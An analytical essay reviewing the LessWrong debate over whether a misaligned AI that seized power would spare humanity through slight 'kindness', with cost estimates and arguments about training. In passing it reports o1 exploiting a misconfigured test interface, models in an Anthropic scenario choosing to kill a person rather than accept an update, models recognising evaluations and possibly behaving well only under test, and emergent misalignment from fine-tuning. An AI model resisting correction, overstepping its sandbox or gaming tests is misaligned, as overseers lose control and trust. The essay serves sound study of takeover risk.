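# Would a Misaligned AI Spend a Little to Keep Humans Alive?

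## The claim, and what sparing humanity would cost

A misaligned AI is one whose aims seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Researchers who worry about such systems use "takeover" to mean misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power over the world. Since 2023, researchers who agree about much else have disagreed about whether people would survive a takeover. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, holds that an AI that had seized power might still care about humans very slightly, and that this could be enough for it to spare them, because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, expect everyone to die.

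Both sides think the danger would continue after any fighting. An AI in control of the world would probably want more factories, more power and a great many spacecraft, and could build them very fast. This expansion could boil the oceans or strip the land, making Earth uninhabitable even if the AI had no wish to harm its inhabitants.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gave the standard version of the argument on LessWrong, the online forum where most of this debate has taken place. He assumed that the AI is indifferent to whether humans survive. Such an AI would still have uses for the things people live on. Plants and animals store energy, and Soares recalled, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. With that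 energy the AI could think or build faster and launch its space probes sooner. The Sun would supply far more energy, but if the AI surrounded it with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze.

People often answer that an AI would not bother to harvest the biosphere, which holds very little energy compared with the Sun or the asteroids. Soares replied that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so long as harvesting the biosphere yields more energy than it uses.

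Soares's second reason was that people who have just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. He thought killing them would be easier than watching all of them indefinitely. He also did not expect trade to protect them. Humans keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same matter into something they would like better, and the number of horses fell steeply once there were cars. Many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody enjoys having them around. Soares granted that an AI that felt that way about humans would spare them.

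### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied in the comments on the essay. He accepted that development at full speed would wreck the human habitat, and thought humans were more likely to die from a ruined climate than from a Dyson sphere. But he guessed that the AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by developing at full speed. If the gain is that small, even a tiny preference for or against humans matters more to the outcome than the resources do. Soares's argument therefore works only if the AI is almost exactly indifferent to humans.

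Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. A billionth would be $100,000. Human societies spend far more than $100 a year on preserving the environment, and he thought they would also spend more than that on helping aliens or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in.

Christiano calls the preference that would save people "kindness", by which he means caring that whatever weak agents already exist get what they want. (Soares calls it "pseudokindness" because the ordinary word has too many other connotations.) An AI that merely liked having humanlike things around would not be kind in this sense, since it could replace the existing humans with ones more to its taste. An AI is slightly kind if it would devote only about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources to this preference. The claim here is only that slight kindness would be enough to save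 people; whether training would leave an AI with any is a separate question.

Guarding against a rival superintelligence would also take few of an AI's resources. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on the risks of advanced AI, added that assigning several superintelligent police to every human would take few resources compared with feeding that human. These estimates apply to an AI that has already secured control. Christiano stressed that an AI still fighting for control might find killing people much more useful.

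### Working out the price

The cost in sunlight is simple geometry. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius, about 6,400 km. By the time sunlight gets here it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun, about 150 million km. Earth's share is one area divided by the other:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that enclosed the Sun and left a gap for Earth would give up a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. Keeping only the people alive takes far less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or roughly two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output.

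Delay would be a larger loss to the AI than either figure. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the number of stars within reach of a civilisation starting from Earth at between 10²¹ and 10²³, so a permanent gap in one Dyson sphere would be negligible. But if the fastest way to industrialise ruins Earth, an AI that works around the inhabitants sends out its spacecraft later than it could have. Christiano guessed that this delay would be closer to a month than a year, or hours or days on the picture of extremely fast technological growth that he associates with MIRI.

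Setting out later puts fewer resources within reach because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. Distant galaxies recede until nothing leaving Earth, not even light, can ever reach them. In the standard cosmological model, a light signal sent today could eventually reach a region with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies. That radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the fraction of volume lost each year is three times the fraction of radius lost, or 3 / 16.5 billion, which Ord gives as about one part in five billion. That is about three galaxies a year. The fraction is much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

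A month's delay then costs about one part in 60 billion. A day costs one part in 1.8 trillion. Run backwards, the same rate shows how much room there is in Christiano's guess: a trillionth of the reachable universe pays for a little under two days of delay, and a billionth pays for five years. He could be wrong about the month by a factor of ten and the price would still be under a billionth. (A month is also a quarter of a galaxy, which does not sound like a small thing to give up, and some critics think an AI would look at it that way.)

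Ord, writing about human civilisation, concluded that it has no need to hurry. A year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the spacecraft, or the chance of surviving until the launch, by one part in five billion. As Ord had written in *The Precipice* (2020), the relative loss is what matters. An AI that reasoned this way about its own departure would have little reason to object to a month's delay for humans' sake.

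How much an AI would give up to spare humanity also depends on what it saves. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes three options. The AI might keep Earth habitable, ruin the planet but keep people in shelters, or keep people only as uploads, which are digital copies of their brains that a computer can store or run. Greenblatt also thinks delay would probably be the largest part of what the AI gives up.

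| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's estimate of the price, as a share of long-run resources | Equivalent delay at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably under a billionth | Under five years |
| Living people, in shelters | Less than preserving Earth, more than uploads | Greenblatt's own guess: probably under a month |
| Uploads only | Around a trillionth, possibly less | About two days |

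These are guesses about technology that nobody has built, and they assume an AI that is patient and has no competitors. Greenblatt points out that an AI might discount the future so steeply that waiting a month would lose it far more than a millionth of everything it valued. Several AIs racing for territory could each lose a substantial share by stopping to protect people. An AI that cared only slightly about people would not accept losses that large.

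### Arnault's $77

In September 2024, Yudkowsky used the sunlight figure against a different group, supporters of "effective accelerationism", a loose online movement in favour of building AI quickly. They had been arguing that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky compared this to expecting money from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Earth's share of sunlight, applied to Arnault's $170 billion fortune, comes to $77.18. Arnault will not send you that sum, even though he would hardly notice the loss.

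Perhaps humans could trade for their sunlight. Accelerationists cite Ricardo's law of comparative advantage to support this, and Yudkowsky worked through an example of the law. Freedonia can make ten hot dogs in six hours or fifteen buns in four. Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. Each country wants thirty hot dogs and thirty buns, which takes Freedonia 26 hours of labour and Sylvania 50 if they work alone. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps fifteen of them for thirty of Freedonia's buns, the hours fall to 25 and 45, so both countries gain even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

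The law compares trade with no trade, and assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't guarantee that Sylvania's earnings will feed the Sylvanians, or that Freedonia couldn't gain more by taking their land. After cars arrived, a horse's work was sometimes worth less than the hay it ate. For humans to be worth the $77 of sunlight they would use, they would have to produce more of what a superintelligence values from that sunlight than the superintelligence could. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if they could.

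The essay's argument also depends on some AI wanting all the sunlight. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting this is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that retired to the woods with a small solar panel, the company would count it a failure and build another. He also described a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. o1 had been told to break into a program, but the program failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test, started a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the secret it was looking for. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that training on hard problems produces tenacity. The test is decent evidence of tenacity within an assigned task, but it has much less bearing on whether an AI's own goals would extend to the Sun's entire output. For that, Yudkowsky relied on a more abstract argument, that a mind with many goals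 probably has at least one that a little more energy would always further.

In a note at the end, Yudkowsky said he meant to refute the step from "the solar system is large" to "superintelligences will leave us alone even if they are misaligned". Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. If an AI did want humans to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since a fraction of the sunlight that already falls on Earth would be enough. Yudkowsky is right about this, and Christiano's argument does not conflict with it. Christiano claimed that even a weak reason to spare humans is enough when doing so takes few resources, not that the small amount is itself a reason.

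Zack M. Davis, a regular writer on LessWrong, made roughly this complaint in the comments. He found the conditional claim obvious and asked why Yudkowsky had not engaged with Christiano's case, since refuting the argument from comparative advantage does not show that superintelligence will kill everyone. The essay's title does say, without conditions, that superintelligences will not spare Earth. Davis also thought Arnault was a bad example, because he has given eight-figure sums to charity, and anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. Another commenter put Arnault's giving at around $100 million. As a fraction of his $170 billion, that is more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

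Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, and you are not one of them. Other commenters answered that he turns strangers down partly because there are billions of them, whereas there is only one Earth to spare. But one reader suggested that a superintelligence might have other petitioners, starting with all the earlier AI models that led up to it. By then the commenters had moved on from the size of the solar system to what an AI would care about, which is where Christiano had wanted the discussion to start.

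In a separate criticism, a commenter argued that showing trade is not guaranteed to beat violence does not show that violence wins. People fight back, and an AI that preys on others gives its fellow AIs a reason to fear it. Human resistance would mostly stop being a problem for the AIs once a takeover is complete, because by definition they would then hold effectively all the power, but other AIs' fear might still be a problem for an AI that preys on others.

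### Why argue about it at all

Everyone in this dispute thinks takeover would be terrible. Christiano called the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anybody does. They object to how confidently others say that everyone will die.

Shulman made this argument most fully. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that death was nearly certain. If that is false, the claim frightens people into a priority they might not otherwise share. Shulman compared it to a climate activist saying that one missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. He thought this mattered even more because the claim was so convenient for the people making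 it.

Soares replied, with some exasperation, that his essay dealt only with an AI that was truly indifferent, and he added a line at the top saying so. He had not thought much about how a few humans might survive, because he cares mainly about the long-term future and what happens to everything humanity might have reached. People living on in an alien zoo, or inside an asteroid converted into a computer, would have lost nearly all of it. He suspected that most people would agree with him on reflection. He also saw no plausible route to such survival that did not involve something he would call death, and he felt no more obliged to mention the possibility than a believer in heaven would feel obliged to mention heaven when warning a friend about a cliff.

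That is a fair defence of the essay, but it supports the flat predictions less well. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, Soares kept the condition, saying that people tend to die as a side effect if the AIs do not care about them at all. But *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement co-written by Soares and Yudkowsky, gives human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, though it denies that the book's title expresses complete certainty. Predictions this strong need more than the claim that an indifferent AI would kill people. They also need a reason to think that the AI will be indifferent,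 or so nearly indifferent that nobody is saved. Soares had given his reason in 2023, though he did not defend it at length. He said that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reconsiders its own values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

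## Would training leave an AI with a little kindness?

Soares wrote *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) for readers who took him for a human chauvinist. He would count the future a success if it filled up with strange artificial or alien minds having fun in ways he could hardly follow. He wants everyone, aliens included, to get to enjoy what they enjoy, and he wants AIs to share that wish. But he regards it as a human value like any other, which other minds won't necessarily find compelling even though it concerns them too. He expects training to leave it out of an AI unless somebody works out how to put it there.

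He illustrated this with two parables. In one, humans travelling among the stars meet the drones of an Ant Queen. The drones want to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so the drones offer to trade. When the humans ask whether all sentient life respects other sentient life, the drones reply that such respect is a human peculiarity. In the other parable, two engineers reassure themselves that their AI's values will at least be complicated. The AI burns everyone for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows that are all different and that nobody watches. Soares said he was stating his position, not arguing for it.

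### The one example

Christiano, replying in the comments, did not dispute the title but objected to the impression the parables give, that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. He reasoned from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures cannot reward or punish them. People kill cows to get something else they want, but he thought they would not do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He estimated that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of whatever weak agents exist.

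Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to think it about 90% likely that an AI would give less than a trillionth of its resources to keeping humans alive. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the one example we have, and he wanted to know why they were so confident.

Part of his case is that human preferences are a jumble, varying between people and within each person. If an AI's preferences are a jumble too, it has many chances to end up with some kindness. Suppose, for illustration, that each of an AI's drives has a 1% chance of including some care for existing weak agents, independently of the rest. With 100 drives, the chance that none of them includes such care is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 drives, it is about 0.004%. These figures depend heavily on the drives being independent. If a single fact about the training process settles whether any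 of them are kind, having more drives doesn't make kindness more likely.

Christiano also argued that selection would have almost no effect on such small amounts of kindness. An animal that gives away a trillionth of its food leaves as many descendants as one that gives away nothing, and an AI with a comparable inclination would score just as well in training. So whether a mind has a trace of kindness depends on which minds evolution and training tend to produce when several would do equally well. He had no idea how often evolved life would be kind, and did not think anyone else knew enough to be nearly certain about AIs.

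Soares later paraphrased Christiano's argument. We have seen kindness arise once, so we might start at about a 50% chance that it will arise again. Arguments about the peculiarities of human development might lower that to 10%, but they shouldn't lower it to 0.1% for a preference this weak. Christiano had used similar numbers. He could see the arguments getting to 50% or somewhat lower, and thought that roughly 0% was a joke.

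Some readers doubted that humans are a good example of kindness toward weaker creatures. One loathed factory farming enough to spend a large fraction of their own resources on ending it, but would not mind a future with no chickens. This weakens Christiano's argument less than it seems, because kindness in his sense covers only creatures that already exist. Soares similarly suspected that people would rather improve weaker creatures than give them what they want, but that is a dispute about what kindness is.

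### Was human kindness a fluke?

The simplest objection Christiano expected was that nobody knows how to align an AI at all. He replied that human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it.

Another objection was that Christiano was behaving like the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Every species might look at its own oddities and assume that they are common. Christiano agreed that this would ruin an argument that AIs will like art, since humans only think to ask about art because they like it. But he argued that any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would ask whether the AI will kill them, so humans did not choose that question because they are kind.

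The sample may still be biased. A species presumably has to cooperate on a very large scale before it can build an AI. If kindness is a by-product of that cooperation, most species that ask whether an AI would be kind will be kind themselves, and their own kindness will be weak evidence about minds that came about in some other way.

Christiano argued that training could make AIs kind by accident, even if human kindness is only care for kin or attachment to babies misdirected at others. Developers select AIs for doing things people like and for appearing kind, and the effects of that selection could be misdirected too. He saw no reason why such accidents would produce kindness in humans but not in AIs. If anything, he thought humans had more to gain from being unkind.

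A related suggestion is that evolution had to fit the plan of a brain into a genome, which left room only for crude rules such as "be nice to those around you". But humans can tell the strong from the weak and relatives from strangers, and they still care a little about all of them, so the genome's limited space does not explain much. Machine learning also takes crude shortcuts, and Christiano thought kindness was about as plausible a result of those as of evolution's. He responded similarly to the idea that kindness comes from culture and moral norms. Whatever effect culture had on humans, they are also kind to animals that never took part in it.

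Another objection is that one example, humans, is too little to overturn a strong expectation that kindness is rare. Christiano replied that this expectation is a guess about the range of possible minds, and has less evidence behind it than the example does. If kindness were as arbitrary as a fondness for a particular squiggle, we would not expect to find it in the first intelligent species we looked at. This seems right, but while one example is good evidence against the claim that kindness almost never arises, it is very poor evidence of how often it does.

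### Yudkowsky's list of accidents

Yudkowsky's confidence rests on a story about where human kindness came from, which has about ten parts in Christiano's summary. In it, early humans needed to trade favours and were not clever enough to keep explicit accounts of favours and kinship. They tended to be allied with whoever lived nearby, and they understood other people by empathy. Later they had religions and believed in objective morality, for reasons that could have gone differently. Christiano took Yudkowsky to conclude that perhaps 5% of alien species would be nice, and essentially no AIs.

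Yudkowsky and Soares have since given a fuller account in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. When you see somebody drop a rock on their toe, you wince. They guess that this is because our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way for evolution to build a predictor was to reuse each person's own brain to simulate other people's. Our ancestors would then have felt some of what they simulated. An AI starts without a humanlike brain to reuse or a body like ours, and must learn from scratch how to model creatures unlike itself, so it can come to predict pain without anything resembling a wince.

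They think the timing mattered too. Humans evolved friendship, romantic love and family love before they could get the same benefits through explicit reasoning, and the feelings blurred into a general goodwill. Aliens who were better at mathematics when they started living in groups might instead have evolved exact instincts about kinship, caring to one degree about an individual who shares 50% of their heredity and to another about one who shares 12.5%. Human kindness also depended on cultural accidents. They believe Christian universalism played a real part in ending slavery, and are unsure that humanity would have reached the same place without it. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think kindness is much less likely still in an AI that developed by solving artificial problems and predicting human text.

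Christiano thought the list of accidents undermined the conclusion drawn from it. Each accident seems to have made humans somewhat kinder, and the effects seem to add up. The sum of many independent effects varies less, relative to its average, than a single effect does. With ten equal effects, the relative spread is 1/√10, or about a third, of what it would be with one. Humans might well be an extreme case if one strange event had made them kind, but if ten did, other species probably have ten accidents of their own, some of which will also make them kinder.

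This assumes that each cause adds some kindness on its own. If kindness required all ten, and each had an independent, even chance of occurring, it would arise about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). Yudkowsky and Soares treat empathy as closer to a requirement, calling it the foundation of everything valuable about humans, while Christiano treats it as one of several contributions. Neither has a way to find out which is right, and I suspect nobody will until we understand much better where human kindness comes from.

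Even if Christiano is right about that, averaging over alien species doesn't settle much about AIs, which might lack every item on the list. So he listed separate reasons that AIs might be kind. They train in an environment where being kind to humans is a very good strategy, they learn to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and people strongly expect them to appear kind. Yudkowsky expects such pressures to produce something like ice cream and condoms, which satisfy drives that evolution gave us without serving the purposes those drives evolved for. Christiano pointed out that, on Yudkowsky's own account, weaker pressures of the same sort left humans with a niceness that survived into modern life.

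Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's points compelling. Evolution mostly shaped human motives while humans were still fairly stupid, and if it had kept optimising humans once they were smart, they would eventually have stopped being so kind. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano thought this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage during training, but he agreed that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability will stop being kind. The pressure against kindness would weaken as the kindness shrank, because a drive that takes up a billionth of an AI's effort barely affects its score. For the same reason, training would do nothing to preserve the kindness that remained.

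### Other ways to be trustworthy

In a 2022 essay, Soares had argued against a more ambitious hope, held by some researchers, that an AI trained among other agents and rewarded for cooperating with them might absorb compassion into its basic goals, much as humans did. These researchers noted that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, apparently because people are good at spotting partners who don't really care about them.

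Soares answered that kindness is only one way to win allies. An agent could instead build up a history of honesty, let others inspect its reasoning, or merge with its allies. Even an agent that adopted some of its partners' goals would have to decide how many to adopt, how long to stay patient and what counts as cheating. Humans settle these questions in a very particular way, and a mind that settled them differently might not be recognisably nice. Soares offered the story about empathy as one example of how a mind's design could matter, and said it did not prove that AIs would have no empathy.

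He was arguing against making niceness the plan for alignment, and these are good reasons not to. They are weaker reasons to doubt that an AI would be slightly kind. An AI could use reputation to solve nearly all its problems of trust and still have a trace of concern from another source.

In the resources for their book's fifth chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares call it unlikely that an AI will care about us even a small amount. They consider Christiano's jumble of preferences in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They agree that people will care slightly about almost any idea they come across, and they expect at least one reader to carry forty-one stones into the house to prove a point about a parable in the book. An AI's training data certainly includes the idea of free people getting what they want, but they guess that picking up preferences from one's surroundings is a human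 quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal ancestry.

That directly answers Christiano, though they offer it only as a guess. They then suppose that the AI does devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to ensuring that free people get what they want. They still expect things to go badly, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one.

### What language models change

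In much of the 2023 argument, people treated an AI as a more or less arbitrary mind. By 2024 some commenters thought this was a mistake. The first very powerful AIs will probably be developed from language models, which learn by predicting human writing, and human writing contains a good deal of kindness. Further training rewards the models for being pleasant to users.

Training an AI to imitate humans would not obviously favor their kinder traits. In the LessWrong discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024), one commenter observed that humans range from Buddha to Stalin, and that a model trained to emulate any of them could behave like either in the right conditions. The commenter also asked how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog to feed them. An AI that could turn all the available energy into descendants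 it cared about might always be in that position. The question is fair for AIs competing over scarce resources, but it has less force for an AI that has already won, because that AI would need to give up so little to keep humans alive.

Another worry is that AIs' capabilities will stop coming from imitation. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), by a researcher who works on AI modelled on the brain, accepts that language models are not ruthless, and says this is because they imitate people who aren't ruthless either. But it argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) will have to work by consequentialism, meaning that it wants certain outcomes and searches for whatever actions bring them about. Such a search turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a plan to drug the human. On this view, developers will either add this sort of search to language models or build superintelligence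 some other way that relies on it.

A commenter replied that an AI built on human imitation might keep humanlike goals even as it became a better planner. The reply matters because developers now add a good deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, on top of imitation. The drugged human is also a strange example of indifference, because an AI that drugs people to make them happy does have a preference about people, though it is for the wrong thing. A ruthless planner could keep a slight preference about people and pursue it in a horrible way.

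Experiments have begun to show how training affects a model's character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or praising Nazis. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions. When the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class, this broader misalignment did not appear. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of character would write the code, as well as how to write it.

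If training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour affects a model this widely, training on good behaviour might too. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares called the paper's result only slightly good news. They doubt that whatever the model represents as "goodness" would turn out well if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could. They also distinguish having a concept of goodness from being motivated by it. A model that light training can push towards virtue or vice may be playing characters, and the experiment does not show what drives the mechanism that picks the character.

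The second point is stronger here, since Christiano's argument doesn't require an AI to pursue goodness as hard as it can. Others had already made this point in the 2023 comments. One commenter argued that a superintelligence must understand kindness very well, as it must many things, without valuing it at all. They put the chance that the first superintelligences would have literally no kindness at about 90%, but admitted that the number was mostly made up.

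### Why kind behaviour in tests says little

Most language models are helpful to most people most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, but they consider this weak evidence of friendliness, because developers train models repeatedly until they behave that way, and a model can play a character, such as a grizzled sea captain, without becoming that character.

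Their point is easy to put in terms of probability. Seeing kind behaviour should multiply the odds that an AI is kind by

P(kind behaviour | kind) / P(kind behaviour | not kind)

If training makes both kinds of AI behave kindly, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds hardly move.

Tests are also weak evidence because models can often tell when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. An unkind AI that suspects it is being tested has a reason to act kindly until the test is over. And no test can put a model in the situation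 that matters, where it holds all the power and knows that nobody can correct it.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look at behaviour in unusual conditions, and find a lot to worry about. In one scenario invented by Anthropic, nine of ten models chose to kill a person rather than accept an update, or at least acted out that choice. ChatGPT has fed users' delusions during long conversations, although it will explain, when asked, that doing so is harmful. These cases are decent evidence that developers haven't made AIs robustly benevolent, but weak evidence against slight kindness. Humans also do terrible things under pressure, and Christiano still estimates their kindness at over a millionth. A preference worth a billionth of an AI's resources would decide its actions only when almost nothing else was at stake, and the models facing an update had a good deal at stake.

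## Would that kindness keep people alive?

If training leaves an AI slightly kind and it takes over anyway, it might use a billionth of its resources to help weak agents get what they want, including the eight billion people on Earth. Soares agreed in 2023 that even a trillionth could give people a decent chance of an enjoyable future if the AI used it to satisfy their preferences in exactly the right way. He doubted that the AI would find the right way.

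### What the AI would think people want

An AI that set out to satisfy people's preferences could go by what they say they want, what their choices suggest they want, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The last of these is called their extrapolated volition. Soares thought that only something close to extrapolated volition would turn out well, and that few of the things an AI might count as helping would be close to it.

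Soares expected that if the AI granted people wishes, only the most careful and conscientious would use them in ways that left themselves alive and well. Similarly, an AI that came across a baby and wanted to satisfy its preferences would have to decide whether to let it grow up. Soares was confident that a superintelligence could work out which answer humans would approve of, but he doubted that it would care about that answer more than the others. He had already argued in *Niceness is unnatural*, his 2022 essay on AIs trained to cooperate, that a very different mind's version of niceness might not look nice to humans.

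He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. Soares might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could raise them to a higher state in which they learned the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it about friendship rather than grant its desires or leave it alone. Someone willing to spend $5 on giving the fish what they want may therefore never do so, because they would rather spend it on something else. Similarly, an AI that began by wanting to help humans might find that it preferred to improve them.

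Christiano thought this misdescribed how people help. Most people would change their plan if they learned that the creatures they were helping hated it. He allowed that some utilitarians might press on, but thought they were unusual. He then imagined humans in the AI's place, about to reach some weak aliens whom they have no reason to kill and care about a little. One alien thinks the humans may let the aliens carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will remake it in a way that is about as bad as murder. Christiano expected readers to find the second alien's certainty odd. He argued that trying to respect someone's preferences usually involves some idea of autonomy, and that a helper doesn't need to extrapolate your volition to learn that you don't want to die.

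Soares answered that he was picturing people who agree to every change and end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start, not people who fought off their helpers. To illustrate, if each change left 97% of what you care about intact, a hundred changes would leave about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). He also said that plenty of teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if given the power.

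One reader asked why the humans in these stories couldn't leave the aliens alone. If they feared that power would ruin the aliens, the reader argued, they could choose not to give them any. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, also treated non-intervention as the simplest form of kindness. The AI would set aside some computing power, run people and their surroundings on it as a sealed world, and not interfere. Nesov admitted that a sealed world can still ruin itself, since the danger from AI arose on Earth without any outside interference.

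A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* described a harder case. Conscious beings on some planet love paperclips, and their conventional morality holds that the best possible future is for everyone, children included, to become paperclips. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand a violent intervention. The case shows that human respect for the wishes of others has limits, and an AI's respect might have limits that humans would dislike. But the humans in the story intervene to stop a whole population from dying, so the case is a poor model of how an AI's kindness would lead to extinction.

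Most people say they want to live, act as though they do, and would presumably still want to after thinking about it, so nearly every way of reading their preferences gives the same result. Soares's objection is therefore a good reason to expect that a slightly kind AI would treat people strangely, and perhaps terribly, but a much weaker reason to expect that they would die.

Soares moved partway towards this view. He had first guessed that the range of possible preferences was so wide that people would end up dead, though he wasn't sure he'd put that above 90%. By the end of the exchange he was taking more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep the existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, because preferences about existing agents might be a common way for an AI's drives to turn out. He thought this argument plausibly raised the chance to at least one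 in a thousand, and said he didn't know where he would end up. He can't have moved very far, since the supplement to his 2025 book still calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI alters them, without their informed consent, into extremely different people. An AI that rewired everyone to approve of it would have killed them all by that definition, even if their bodies were still alive.

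### Whether the kindness would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought an AI might well have no kindness to begin with. But he expected that even an AI with some kindness would lose it through reflection, as it thought through and revised its own values. Kindness as Christiano defines it depends on the concepts "agent", "weak", "existing" and "preferences". Habryka suspected that all of these are confused, and that a much more intelligent mind would replace them with better ones.

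He compared Christiano to somebody from a pre-modern society who hears about the future and finds it weird that its people will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make the plants grow. Habryka doesn't feel that he has been harsh to the gods. He no longer thinks there is anything there to be kind to, although he likes them aesthetically. He expected an AI to look back on its concern for existing humans in the same way. (Christiano had guessed that humanity would still pay its trillionth for gods that hardly anyone believes in, so it isn't obvious which of them the comparison helps.)

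Another commenter imagined a society of three-year-olds building an AI and arguing about whether it would be kind to stuffed animals. The AI might be kind to them for a while and then grow out of it.

Habryka thought his own concern would more likely than not change like this. On reflection, he might give no special weight to the beings who happened to be alive in 2022, because so many others could exist and might deserve it more. An AI that still cared about something humanlike might care most about an exaggerated ideal of it. He speculated that a language model's ideal human might be a mind far better than any real person at producing internet text.

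Christiano took this as a claim about what humans would do if they thought for a long time, and he disagreed. He did not expect them to eliminate 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures. He said that utilitarians are typically impartial between those who exist and those who might, but that few other people are. Habryka objected that he hadn't meant utilitarianism in particular, only that a concept like this could be interpreted in thousands of ways and that different minds would reach different conclusions.

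Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans would, on reflection, end the lives of people who wanted to keep living. He could imagine deciding to end copies of himself to free up resources, but that was partly because his present self would accept the decision. He also expected many agents to make trades or binding commitments before they finished reflecting, which would let their earlier values keep some influence.

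Others argued that an AI with any kindness would protect that kindness. If it saw that reflecting on its values was leading somewhere horrifying, it would stop, or steer towards something it still recognised as kind. Habryka replied that he didn't expect the process to horrify the AI going through it. He knew people whose reflection had led them to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. He found that process horrifying, although they had endorsed it.

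This reply is good, because steering protects an AI from changes that it can foresee and would dislike, while Habryka was worried about changes that look like improvements at every step. Soares had a similar worry when he imagined people agreeing to each alteration of themselves. On the other hand, a concept that has several possible readings can still rule out some actions. One commenter pointed out that caring about fish might mean maximising their pleasure, preserving the kind of habitat they evolved in, or interfering with them as little as possible. You can probably find something to do that is better than killing the fish on all three readings.

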